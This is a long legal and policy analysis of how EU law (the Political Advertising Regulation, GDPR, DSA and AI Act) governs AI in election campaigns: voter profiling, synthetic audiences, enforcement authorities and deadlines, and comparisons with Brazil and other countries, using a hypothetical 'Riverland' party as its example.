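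According to *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024), the case combined a slow analysis of systemic risks with a hurried response to a political crisis from the start. The analysis is slow partly because the law requires the Commission to prove that a company's precautions as a whole were inadequate. That takes internal documents, and Regnier says the Commission now demands a great many of them from TikTok. Dan Barna, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, has complained that the damage was already done and that Europe needs rapid response instead of findings after the fact. The procedure is unlikely to deal with a video posted in the week of a May 2027 vote, but if it works, it will change how the platform handles the next election.

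The Commission has gone further against TikTok on other subjects. In November 2026 it told the company to change its "For You" feed, which it believes can draw children and vulnerable users towards harmful content. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported. Although the case does not concern elections, it answers one of Geese's doubts, since the Commission is evidently willing to demand changes to a recommender system.

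In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, though the decision did not concern elections or AI. The Commission objected to X's blue tick, which anyone could buy and which misled users about whose accounts X had verified. It also objected to X's archive of advertisements and to the obstacles X put in the way of researchers who wanted public data. The Commission left open the part of its investigation that would matter most for political deepfakes, which covers illegal content and X's measures against manipulation.

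Two of the practices behind the fine also affect unpaid posts. A paid verification tick can make an anonymous account that spreads a fake speech look trustworthy. Paid advertisements are supposed to be archived, but there is no archive of unpaid posts, so researchers who want to know how many unlabelled deepfakes a platform showed before an election depend on the data access that X had obstructed.

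## Voter profiling and synthetic audiences

A platform's software largely decides who sees the hospital video. For Riverland's paid online advertisements, the campaign manager wants to use the party's own voter scores instead. The scoring tool looks for patterns in the records of people whose views the party already knows, including their street, age and the petitions they signed, and uses those patterns to score everyone else on the list. A score of 70 means the software estimates a 70% chance that the person will vote for Riverland. The manager plans to pay to reach only people who score from 20 to 85, because those above will vote for the party anyway and those below almost certainly won't.

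EU law restricts voter profiling more tightly than writing a slogan or running a chatbot. But these restrictions apply only when personal data is used, and AI also makes it easy to tailor messages without it.

### The targeting rules

Chapter III of the Political Advertising Regulation covers targeting techniques, which use personal data to show an advertisement only to certain people or to exclude certain people from seeing it. Excluding committed supporters is therefore targeting, as is selecting undecided voters. The chapter also covers ad-delivery techniques, so its rules can apply even when a party chooses no audience, if the platform's software directs the advertisement to the people most likely to click.

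Article 18 of the European Union's regulation on political advertising allows online targeting and ad delivery that use personal data only if the data came from the person concerned, that person gave separate, explicit consent, and there is no profiling based on special category data. The preamble rules out some ways around these conditions, such as treating a voter's public posts as a substitute for consent. It also suggests that sellers of advertising let customers combine no more than five categories of data.

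Some targeting remains legal. Suppose a Riverland voter enters her age and postcode on the party's website and ticks a separate box that lets the party use both to choose which political advertisements she sees. The party may show her an advertisement about the school in her town, but it may not also target her using a guess about how she votes, even if she agrees to that. According to heise, Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, describes Articles 18 to 20 as special rules that go beyond the GDPR.

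Article 18 also prohibits using a person's data if the controller knows with reasonable certainty that the person is at least a year below voting age. Controllers do not have to collect extra data to find out, so the rule mainly affects parties that already know people's ages, for example from a youth camp list.

A party may send its newsletter to members, former members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, as long as it relies only on subscription data that they provided. The exception no longer applies if the party uses personal data to "further select the recipients and the messages they receive". If Riverland's mailing software sends a farming edition to rural members and a hospital edition to older ones, the party needs those members' separate consent, as it would for anyone else. Ordinary mailing software can sort recipients this way, so a party could easily lose the exception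 without noticing.

Article 18(4) entitles people who refuse consent to an equivalent way of using the online service "without receiving political advertising". Taken literally, this means a news site that asks for consent would have to offer refusers a version with no political advertising at all, even untargeted. Under Recital 81, that version would only have to exclude the data processing, which is probably what the legislators meant. Because of the Article's wording, a cautious publisher may still prefer never to ask for consent.

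The EDPB (2026), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, is preparing guidelines on Articles 18 and 19. It gathered opinions at an online event on 27 March 2026, early in the drafting, and no final text seems to have appeared since. According to the EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026), only six of the 232 participants came from parties, politicians or campaign organisers. Publishers and advertising companies complained that they had no ready-made tools for collecting the required consent and that building them cost too much. Several participants said the easiest way to comply was to avoid Articles 18 and 19 altogether. Some wanted a higher standard of consent than the GDPR's, but others replied that guidelines cannot add one to the law.

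### Disclosing AI, and the right against automated decisions

Article 19 requires a controller that targets political advertising to publish its policy on these techniques, keep records and assess the risks to people's rights every year. Each advertisement must come with an explanation of which groups the controller chose, why, and with what categories of data. The explanation must also include "meaningful information" about any AI system that helped to target or deliver the advertisement.

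Article 19 does not require a campaign to disclose that AI wrote an advertisement. Viewers must be told about the AI if it selects 500 people to see an advertisement written by a copywriter, but the article does not apply if AI writes an advertisement that is shown to everyone. The Commission can add to the article's list of required information, but only for controllers who use targeting or ad-delivery techniques, so a duty to disclose AI authorship would need another legal basis.

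Participants at the EDPB's event suggested explaining what the AI did, such as ranking people, predicting their reactions or excluding them, and separating the sponsor's choices from the platform's. One speaker cited internal research suggesting that such transparency barely changes people's views and does not undo the effects of microtargeting. The explanations may be more useful to rivals and journalists, who can request the targeting information free of charge under Article 20, as can researchers, election observers and some civil society groups.

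Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. If the decision uses special category data, the controller needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on it. Riverland therefore couldn't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee upload the list. But a voter with a score of 15 only misses an advertisement, which affects them far less than losing a loan would.

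The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that showing someone particular content through a recommender system may be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably when the consequences for that person can be serious. A system that showed people with low scores messages that discouraged voting would come closer to such a decision than one that chose between two slogans.

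The table gives the likely result for four uses of AI. The last column relies on the Commission's draft guidelines.

| Use | Targeting rules | GDPR | Point 8(b) of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring voters from a party database | Scores cannot select the audience for online advertisements | Applies, with its ban on processing political opinions | Probably outside if staff only receive a list; inside if the tool also delivers advertisements |
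| Inferring views from ordinary data | As above | As above, once the inference concerns politics | Inside for ad targeting; outside for objective research |
| Tailoring text to a place or web page | Do not apply without personal data; location data is disputed | Does not apply without personal data | Writing outside; automated placement probably inside |
| Testing on a synthetic audience | Do not apply to the test | Depends on the data behind the simulation | Probably outside |

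### Scoring voters from a party database

Riverland's manager cannot use the scores to choose who sees the online advertisements, because each score is an estimate of someone's politics. Under recital 79, calling the group "priority B" does not change this. People who score between 20 and 85 also have a political label, since "undecided" describes a voter's opinions.

The underlying data would be a problem even without the scores. Members gave their details to join and petition signers gave theirs to support a petition, so neither group has consented to political advertising. If a man tells a canvasser he is angry about the hospital, the canvasser's note may well count as data from the man himself, but a note of his neighbour's claim that he votes for a rival party does not.

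Article 18 wouldn't stop the manager from printing the list and sending canvassers to the same people's doors, or from mailing them letters. The GDPR still applies, but its exception for political bodies hardly covers someone who signed one petition two years ago.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act do not mention voter scoring. Their closest example is donor-prediction software, which they place outside point 8(b). Voter scoring uses much the same technique, and only party staff see the scores. Scoring software that also places advertisements would be high-risk, like other ad-targeting software. It could not use the Article 6(3) exemptions because it profiles people.

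EPD wants the category to include voter analysis so that it covers such tools, which it calls "Cambridge Analytica-style", after the consultancy that used data from millions of Facebook profiles for political campaigns. It objects to a draft example that excludes sociological agencies when they only inform the public or other interested parties, because the same analysis is often a direct step towards microtargeting.

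This is a convincing account of purpose, because campaigns score voters to influence them. But the AI Act itself sets the condition of direct exposure, and guidelines cannot remove it. EPD could reply that the Act's examples of excluded systems are administrative and logistical tools, and that sorting a population by its politics is neither administrative nor logistical. The Commission's rule on linked systems would already address much of EPD's concern where scoring and ad delivery work as one product. Scores that guide canvassers or letters would probably remain outside that rule.

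### Inferring views from ordinary data

A campaign can guess people's politics without a party database. Speakers at the EDPB's event said that political targeting increasingly relies on personal values and on personality traits inferred from writing style or shopping habits. A language model can read someone's posts and label the writer "anxious" or "open to change" without mentioning politics.

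Recital 79 covers ordinary data that a controller uses to sort people by political or religious belief. If Riverland targets people labelled "anxious" because they tend to vote for it, the label is a proxy for a political one, and the ban seems to apply because the recital covers such sorting whatever the label. But almost anything can be a proxy for politics. Riverland could target women under 40 in two towns because it polls well among them or because the advertisement is about nurseries, and the audience and data would be the same in both cases.

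Participants at the event repeatedly said they could not tell where permissible personalisation ends and prohibited profiling begins. It would be sensible to draw the line based on the party's reason for choosing an audience, which Article 19 already requires controllers to disclose. A party that wrote "these people tend to support us" would be admitting that it had guessed their political views. If it wrote "parents of young children", that might be true, but an authority would need the party's internal records to check.

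According to the EDPB, the Digital Services Act's ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive data applies even if the platform has a valid legal basis and an exception under the GDPR. A user's explicit consent would therefore not allow a platform to target advertisements by political opinion.

Under the AI Act, point 8(b) covers systems that turn such inferences into targeted advertising, but not the same inferences when they are made in a university's model of electoral behaviour or by a research agency whose sole function is to inform.

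### Tailoring text to a place or a web page

Riverland's text generator could write forty versions of the farm subsidy advertisement, one for each village, naming the local dairy and the nearest hospital. Printing them in village newsletters would not be a targeting technique, because the definition requires personal data and the party would use none. The same is true of contextual advertising, which matches an advertisement to the page it appears on. For example, the subsidy advertisement would appear beside an article on milk prices for every reader.

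*Politisches Microtargeting von vier Parteien war rechtswidrig* (Rochel, 2026) reports the fear that parties use microtargeting to make contradictory promises to different groups and the public cannot trace them. Paid contextual advertising is easier to check because each version needs a label and a notice, and online versions belong in the European repository, so a rival could compare what Riverland told all forty villages.

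Tailoring online ads to a place can involve personal data, because a website usually estimates a reader's location from the IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection. Some participants at the EDPB's event thought that publishers could use IP addresses for rough geographical targeting. Others warned that this could become a way around Article 18, especially when companies add further data to locate the reader more precisely. Several participants recommended the Swedish authority's guidance on approximate location as a model.

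On the strict view, Riverland could not limit its online advertisements to its own region without each viewer's explicit consent, because Article 18 has no exception for harmless data. This seems excessive, since living in the region is weak evidence of anyone's politics. The practical solution is to buy space on a regional newspaper's website, whose readers mostly live there.

The AI Act may apply more widely here than the targeting rules. The Commission's draft says that systems for optimising political advertising will include profiling "in many cases", which implies that a system can be high-risk without profiling. Software that chose web pages for Riverland's advertisements would probably fall under point 8(b), although its provider could try to claim an exemption under Article 6(3).

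### Testing messages on simulated voters

The party still doesn't know which version suits which village. A company could rank the versions by testing them on a synthetic audience, such as 500 simulated residents for each village, with ages, jobs and opinions in the proportions that the census and polls suggest.

Whether the GDPR applies depends on what the company builds the simulation from. If it uses only published statistics, the simulated residents don't correspond to real people, and the test involves no personal data. If it uses Riverland's voter file and makes one simulated person for each real one, the software attributes political opinions to identifiable people, and the GDPR applies even if the imitation is poor. Survey answers without names fall somewhere in between, because the remaining details may still identify someone, such as the only 34-year-old vet in a village.

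A pending reform could move this line. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other laws. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that their text contains a relative definition of personal data, backed by a new article on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Under this definition, the same file can be personal data for a party that knows who is behind each code but not for a company that has no realistic way of finding out. A simulation company could then work on Riverland's coded voter file without GDPR duties of its own, but the party would still need an exception to use people's political opinions in this way. The change would probably carry over to Article 18, which relies on the GDPR's concepts. The reform is not law, and negotiations cannot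 begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments.

The targeting rules do not apply to the test, because the party has not addressed an advertisement to anyone. They would apply if Riverland used a simulated person's reaction, in effect a voter score, to decide what the real person saw online. When a campaign targets people, Article 19 also requires it to disclose "any additional analytical techniques", which could include the simulation.

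None of the Commission's examples for point 8(b) mentions synthetic audiences. A university's model of voters falls outside point 8(b) because its purpose is research, but a campaign tests advertisements on a synthetic audience to win votes. The campaign's tool, like the generator that scores its own drafts, would be excluded only if people are not directly exposed to its output.

EPD's proposal would probably remove that defence whenever the ranking decides what voters see. One fair objection is that a party can hold a focus group with real voters and use the result in the same way without any high-risk duties. The counterargument is scale, since testing twenty versions in forty villages would take 800 focus groups but only an afternoon of computing.

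Simulation and contextual placement together let a party find a message for each village, write it and publish it on a local page without using anyone's personal data, so Article 18, Article 19 and the GDPR would not apply at any stage. How much this matters depends on whether the simulations predict real reactions, for which there is little public evidence, and on how much tailoring adds to persuasion. Adapting arguments to the individual added very little in the British chatbot experiments, and adapting them to a village would presumably add less.

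### Decisions against campaigns

In the best-known decision on political targeting, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reprimanded the European Commission in December 2024 over a political campaign on X. The advertisements promoted a proposed law against online child sexual abuse that opponents call "chat control", as heise online's *Advertising for chat control* reported. The privacy organisation noyb had complained in 2023.

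According to noyb, the Supervisor found no explicit consent or other legal basis for using people's sensitive data. It also held that the Commission was a controller and fully liable for the unlawful targeting, though X might be responsible too. An advertiser can therefore break the law by using a platform's targeting options. Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data* (2024) reports that the Supervisor considered stronger measures, such as an order to comply, unsuitable because the Commission no longer processed the data. A noyb spokesperson thought the Supervisor could have imposed a ban.

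National cases have taken longer. During Germany's 2021 federal election campaign, the television show *ZDF Magazin Royale* revealed that all the parties in parliament were microtargeting on Facebook, and asked viewers to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements. noyb used the results to file complaints in March 2023 (noyb, 2026). In letters dated 24 September 2026, after another federal election, Berlin's data protection authority found that the Christian Democrats (CDU), the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left had broken the GDPR.

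The authority issued reprimands but no fines or bans. Its full reasoning is not public because noyb released only the first page of each letter (Rijo, 2026, *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting*). A spokesperson told Rochel that the parties had addressed people according to their presumed political opinions without explicit consent, and that neither the parties nor Meta had properly informed them. The decisions are not yet final. The case against the AfD is still open because the party challenged the authority's right to demand information. The party lost in the Berlin administrative court in March 2026 and appealed.

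These decisions relied on the GDPR alone to treat a platform's guess about someone's politics as special category data, so the protection predates recital 79. The authority noted that it had applied the law as it stood before October 2025. The same targeting would now also break Article 18, but on Facebook it ended more because Meta withdrew from political advertising than because of any regulator.

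The Berlin authority did fine a local CDU association €65,000, though for a letter sent by post. According to Particle.news' *Berlin CDU District Faces €65,000 Data Fine Over 2021 Campaign Mailing*, the association took addresses from the population register and passed them to an advertising company, which sent endorsements of a parliamentary candidate in 2021. The authority thought the letter misleadingly appeared to come from the well-known people named in it. The association has objected, so the fine is not yet binding.

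## Which authority acts, and when

Four parties targeted voters on Facebook during a campaign, and Berlin's data protection authority reprimanded them five years later. The EU has since added more rules and authorities, and a single complaint about a campaign's AI tools can now concern several authorities.

Suppose the Riverland election takes place on Sunday 23 May 2027. On Monday 26 April, a voter writes to the national electoral commission. She had told the chatbot on the Riverland Party's website that she was worried about the hospital and had voted for another party last time. Two days later she saw an unlabelled paid advertisement about the hospital on social media. She suspects that the party used the conversation to give her a voter score, then used the score to target her. She is also annoyed that she mistook the chatbot for a member of staff. The social media company is a very large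 platform with its EU headquarters in Ireland.

### One complaint, four kinds of authority

The electoral commission can act on the missing label only if the government has given it that job. Under Article 22 of the European Union's regulation on political advertising, each member state names its own authorities for labels and notices. Recital 92 suggests media regulators, election authorities or judicial bodies. The authorities must be independent of the advertising industry and of political pressure. They can demand documents from parties and advertising companies, order them to end a breach, fine them and publish their names. They can also inspect the business premises of companies that provide advertising services, but not those of a party that only sponsors an advertisement.

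A state may choose a different authority for online platforms. Its Digital Services Coordinator, the national body that oversees the Digital Services Act, then coordinates the work. None of these authorities can order a label on the chatbot if the party runs it on its own website, because no publisher is involved.

The data protection authority handles the suspicion about the voter score. The regulation makes it directly responsible for enforcing the targeting rules, so its powers don't depend on a government designating an authority. It can make the party explain how it chose the audience, forbid further use of the chat data and impose a fine.

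The maximum fine for a missing label is 6% of the offender's annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. For unlawful targeting, it is the highest GDPR fine, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A platform with a turnover above about €333 million therefore risks a larger fine for a missing label than for unlawful targeting, while a small party risks a larger fine for targeting. If Riverland's annual budget is €2 million, a missing label could cost it at most €120,000. A targeting fine could in theory be far higher, though GDPR fines must be proportionate.

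Only the European Commission can judge whether a very large platform has done enough to protect an election. A voter can complain to her Digital Services Coordinator, but the Commission doesn't have to rule on the advertisement she complained about. The Commission can investigate the platform's systems, accept binding commitments, order interim measures in urgent cases and impose fines.

The chatbot's failure to identify itself falls under the AI Act, which market surveillance authorities enforce. For election systems these are the data protection authorities, as Bressanelli and Bernardi note, but this may not clearly apply to Riverland's chatbot in April 2027. The postponement of the high-risk rules also covers the articles that define which systems are high-risk, so the chatbot would not yet legally be high-risk. The general market surveillance authority and the data protection authority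 could each reasonably think the other should handle the complaint.

If the voter had asked ChatGPT for advice instead, the Commission's AI Office would have been responsible. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gives the office sole charge of assistants whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems inside very large platforms and search engines. ChatGPT falls into both categories, but Riverland's chatbot falls into neither because it runs on another company's model and on the party's own website. Under the amendment's preamble, Commission officials may use information they obtain under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

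| Part of the complaint | Who decides | Strongest measures |
|---|---|---|
| No label on the paid advertisement | The authority for online platforms in the country of the platform's main establishment, here Ireland | Order to end the breach; fine of up to 6% |
| Use of the chat and the score | The data protection authority in Riverland's country for the party, and probably the Irish one for the platform | Ban on using the data; fine of up to €20 million or 4% |
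| The platform's precautions for the election | The European Commission | Changes to the service; fine of up to 6% |
| A chatbot that did not identify itself | The national market surveillance authority | Correction or withdrawal of the system; fine |

### When the platform is in another country

Under the European Union's advertising regulation, the authority in the country of the provider's main establishment takes the lead. According to Recital 97, the main establishment is where the company has its head office or registered office and runs its finances and operations. Under Article 23, the country of the provider also determines which authority oversees the sponsors who hired it. On that wording, an Irish authority would also decide whether the Riverland Party had falsely declared its advertisement non-political, even though the party, the voter and the election are all outside Ireland.

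Coimisiún na Meán's *Transparency & Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation* confirms that the Irish media regulator supervises platforms, search engines, broadcasters and video-sharing services whose main establishment is in Ireland. Google, Meta and TikTok all have their EU headquarters there, so it would be the lead regulator for most paid online campaigning in the EU if those companies sold political ads there, but they do not.

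The lead authority has one month to assess a suspected breach and say what it has done or plans to do. The month starts when the authority receives a reasoned notification with the facts, the legal grounds and a copy of the advertisement or a place to find it. It is paused whenever the authority asks for more information. If Riverland's authority takes a week to prepare the notification, it reaches Ireland on 3 May and the answer is due by 3 June. Voters could therefore learn the outcome eleven days after the vote even if every official meets the deadline.

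In the last month before a vote, the regulation requires authorities to deal with complaints about that election "without undue delay", and breaches in that period count as particularly serious. Advertising companies must also answer official questions faster than usual, though micro and small firms must reply before election day only "where possible". But the lead authority's one-month limit stays the same.

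Riverland's authority can do little if it thinks the Irish answer is too lenient. Under the Digital Services Act, a national coordinator that disagrees with the lead country can take the dispute to EU level. Recital 91 of the advertising regulation rules this out for labels and notices, and limits the Commission to checking whether very large platforms meet their duties towards the European repository. Riverland's authority can request a joint investigation, but the lead authority decides whether to open one. It can also raise the matter in the network of national contact points, which has to meet only twice a year.

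Targeting cases are different because the regulation applies the GDPR's cooperation rules to them. Data protection authorities that disagree can ask the EDPB, their joint board, for a binding decision. A European body could therefore settle a dispute over an advertisement's targeting, but not one over its label. Member states may understandably have wanted to keep the Commission out of national elections, but it's hard to see why that should apply to labels and not to targeting.

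Escalating cases to the European level wouldn't necessarily speed them up. Bressanelli and Bernardi cite research on cross-border GDPR cases that found complicated procedures, inconsistent national practice and imbalances between institutions.

### National enforcement in late 2026

Ireland is the best-documented example of a country that has set up the system. It adopted its rules on 9 October 2025, the day before the regulation applied in full. The electoral commission is the national contact point and handles every provider outside the media regulator's remit, while the Data Protection Commission handles targeting. The three bodies must agree on how to cooperate. Bressanelli and Bernardi praise the electoral commission's complaint form and its answers to common questions. The Irish rules also allow a daily penalty of up to €1,000 for a continuing breach. That might deter a local newspaper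 but would have little effect on Meta, so deterring large companies would depend on the ordinary fine of up to 6%.

It is hard to tell from public information how many other countries have done the same. Member states must publish the contact details of their national contact point, but they have to share the names and tasks of their other authorities only with the network, and only where relevant. In Luxembourg, the media regulator ALIA explains the rules to the public. All member states had to notify the Commission of their penalties by 10 January 2026.

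Hungary is the best-known failure, though the evidence is indirect. On 28 January 2026, the media policy group Mérték published the justice ministry's answer to a freedom of information request. Mérték had asked which authority would enforce the regulation, which penalties applied and whether there was a register of foreign advertisers' legal representatives. The ministry replied that it "does not process data" on these matters. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* takes this as confirmation that Hungary had named no authority and set no penalties. That is the most natural reading, although another ministry could in principle have held the documents.

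The consequences were serious because the official campaign began less than four weeks later. But Hungary's data protection authority had power over targeting throughout, because the regulation itself designates such authorities. If Meta used personal data to limit the "Not Our War" videos to a few municipalities, the authority could have examined that targeting without any decision by the government.

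The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to name authorities, but it has moved slowly on similar failures. Member states had to appoint their Digital Services Coordinators by 17 February 2024. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on several Member States to designate national DSA coordinator* (2024), the Commission sent Bulgaria a letter of formal notice, the first stage of the procedure, ten months later. Belgium, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland received a reasoned opinion, the last stage before court. The advertising regulation had applied in full for ten months by August 2026, and no comparable step over that law seems to be public.

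There is also little evidence of penalties. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, an overview of its work on the regulation, lists technical rules for labels, guidelines, portals for election dates and legal representatives, and the pilot repository. It mentions no sanctions or court action. Some countries may have imposed penalties that attracted no attention abroad. Member states must report the type and amount of their sanctions to the Commission every year, so publishing those reports would be an easy way to find out.

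In September, Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reported a call for a new European digital agency. Such an agency could take over disputes that national authorities cannot now escalate, but only after legislators amended the regulation.

### Why the high-risk rules start in December 2027

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its rules on high-risk systems such as those in point 8(b) of Annex III. The amending regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date to 2 December 2027 for all systems listed in Annex III. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old date.

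The Commission had first proposed in November 2025 that the rules start six months after it decided that enough standards and guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the member states preferred a fixed date. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the rules can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready.

The preamble's two main reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and that the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late too. Keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs more than the legislators considered justified. The European Parliament's research service traces the problem with standards to May 2023, when the Commission asked two European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026.

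These reasons are weaker for election tools than for most high-risk systems. Every member state already had a data protection authority before the AI Act, and these authorities are meant to supervise point 8, though they would have needed more staff. The amendment also sets a later date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so legislators could have set an earlier one for point 8(b). But with an earlier date, a small firm that builds campaign chatbots would have had no standard for testing accuracy or documenting risks, and the final guidelines on what counts as an election system still don't exist.

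Voters can fairly object that they lose protection because public bodies and standards committees missed their deadlines. Civil society's most recent appeal concerns a different part of the Act, the rules on the most powerful models. In a letter that Uuk described in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others asked EU leaders to enforce those rules fully. They complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations. Point 8(b) has the same weakness, because the provider's own description of a system largely decides its class.

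The delay means the high-risk rules will not apply to sixteen months of elections. Sweden, Latvia and three German states voted within about two months of the old date. In 2027, Estonia is due to hold parliamentary elections in March and Finland in April, and France is due to elect a president in the spring. The parliaments elected in 2023 in Greece, Spain, Slovakia and Poland also reach the end of their four-year terms before December. Early elections may change some of these dates. The first European Parliament election under the high-risk rules will be in 2029.

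The campaigns in these elections must still follow the rules on disclosing chatbots and labelling deepfakes. But they are not bound by the duties that apply before a tool reaches voters, such as risk management, accuracy testing and logging. An authority may therefore find no record of what Riverland's chatbot told the voter.

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2) of the amended Act, a system already on the market or in service by December 2027 has to comply with the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. The preamble applies this to a whole "type and model", so a company that lawfully supplied one unit before that date can keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new requirements.

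If a vendor sells a persuasion chatbot to one party in November 2027, it could sell the identical product to twenty parties for the 2029 European election, and no copy would need the documentation or human oversight required of a competitor's new product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a political party isn't a public authority, so a campaign system has no final deadline.

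This gives vendors a reason to launch early, though perhaps not a very strong one, because a chatbot left unchanged for two years will have an outdated model and no information about new events. It is hard to say which updates count as a significant change. Adding new documents about a party's programme probably doesn't, whereas training the model to persuade probably does. Replacing the underlying model lies somewhere in between.

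The rule is also worded for manufactured products. It is easy to tell whether two machines are the same model, but harder with a chatbot that a small firm adapts for each customer. If Riverland launches its bot before the May 2027 election and doesn't change the design, the party can probably keep it without new duties. A party that orders a similar bot under its own name in 2028 would probably be putting a new system into service, even if the same firm wrote most of the code.

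### How long cases take

Hungary's official campaign lasted 50 days. The table compares it with two legal deadlines and with cases from earlier sections.

| Procedure | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary's official election campaign | 21 February to 12 April 2026 | 50 days |
| Lead authority's first assessment under the Political Advertising Regulation | From a complete notification | Up to one month |
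| AI Office's reply to a national authority that asks it to act | From the request | Up to four months |
| Commission's election case against TikTok | Opened 17 December 2024, still open on 8 October 2026 | Nearly 22 months so far |
| Berlin complaints about Facebook targeting | March 2023 to 24 September 2026 | About three and a half years |

The AI Office has four months to say whether it will use its powers. If a national authority had asked it on 26 April 2027 to look at ChatGPT's answers about Riverland, the reply would be due by 26 August, and an investigation would come after that. The office must send the company preliminary findings before it can find a breach, and it may first discuss remedies with the company.

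The last two rows are large or disputed cases, so they don't show how long a routine complaint takes. A phone call may be enough to fix a forgotten label. The Riverland voter's quickest route would probably be to report the advertisement to the platform, because publishers must provide a way to report advertisements that break the rules. Very large platforms must examine each report and tell the sender what they did without undue delay, while smaller publishers only have to make their best efforts to do the same. In the last month before a vote, all publishers have tighter deadlines.

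Late penalties still have some value, since a party that expects a fine may behave better at the next election. They deter less when a party thinks winning is worth the fine, and hardly at all when the people behind a campaign, like the operators of "Not Our War", have not been identified.

For targeting, data protection authorities have a faster option, the GDPR's urgency procedure. Recital 94 says they should be ready to use it because a remedy usually has to be in place before the vote to be effective. Article 66 of the GDPR lets an authority impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months without first going through the usual cooperation with other countries. Riverland's authority could use this in early May to stop the platform from using the chat data, and the order would last until well after the election. The authority could use its ordinary powers against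 the party, because the party and the voter are in the same country.

An authority that does this must act on incomplete evidence. If it bans a party from using its main campaign tool three weeks before a vote and the party later turns out to have had valid consent, the authority will have damaged one side's campaign and cannot undo the harm. An order limited to the disputed data would reduce that risk, since the party could still advertise to everyone in the region. The advertising regulation has no equivalent procedure for labels, so an Irish decision about the missing label would follow the ordinary timetable.

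## Countries with direct rules on AI in campaigns

Brazil, South Korea and more than half of the American states have written rules for AI in politics. These rules give voters some protection that the EU's four laws do not. The United Kingdom has no such rule, but it requires campaigners to put their names on some unpaid posts, which the EU's Political Advertising Regulation does not. The rules in all four countries focus on what voters see and hear, so they mostly do not cover software that voters never see.

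| Kind of tool | Brazil | South Korea | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that writes campaign material | Probably not, if it produces only text | No | No | The promoter's name, but nothing about AI |
| Campaign chatbots | Must identify themselves and may not imitate a candidate | Only if they use a realistic fake voice or image | AI voices on the phone; a few state rules for other bots | No AI rule |
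| General-purpose chatbots asked for voting advice | May not recommend or rank candidates | No | No | No |
| AI images and videos | Labels, a deepfake ban and a blackout around the vote | Ban for 90 days before the vote, labels before that | State laws only | The promoter's name, on some posts |
| Voter profiling and synthetic audiences | No AI rule | No AI rule | No AI rule | No AI rule |

As the last row shows, Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom can rely on general data protection laws, but the United States has no such law at federal level.

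### Brazil: rules from the electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) both writes the detailed election rules and judges violations. In TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), one of the justices argues that this lets the court respond faster than ordinary legislation could. The dates support this argument. The court adopted its main AI rules in early 2024 and unanimously approved a stricter version on 2 March 2026, seven months before the October general election (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). By contrast, the EU's high-risk rules for election systems will start more than three years after legislators adopted them.

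Under the 2024 rules, whoever is responsible for campaign material must state clearly when AI has made or altered its images or sounds, and name the technology. This applies even if nobody sold a service, so a video that party staff make in-house needs the notice too. The requirement doesn't cover written text, so Riverland's farm subsidy leaflet would probably not need a notice.

A campaign may also use chatbots and avatars to talk to voters if it discloses them, but the TSE forbids any simulated conversation with the candidate or another real person. These rules would allow Riverland's bot, which answers under the party's name, but not the bots that imitated Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

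The deepfake ban is stricter. It covers synthetic audio or video that creates or changes the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictitious, to help or harm a candidate. It applies even if the person consents, so candidates may not campaign with AI doubles of themselves. The EU's AI Act would require only a label on the same video.

The 2026 revision added a blackout from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, during which the TSE bars AI content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is correctly labelled. Platforms must remove material that breaks this rule or the labelling rule, on their own initiative or when a court orders it. Platforms that sell promotion for political posts must also give the buyer a field to declare the use of AI.

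According to The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps*, platforms share liability during the campaign if they do not remove illegal content immediately after being notified. A candidate who uses deepfakes can lose their registration, or their seat if they have already won. Part of the legal basis for these penalties is a companion resolution in which the TSE (2026) classes unlawful synthetic content as misuse of the media and, in some circumstances, as abuse of political and economic power.

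### Did Brazil enforce its rules?

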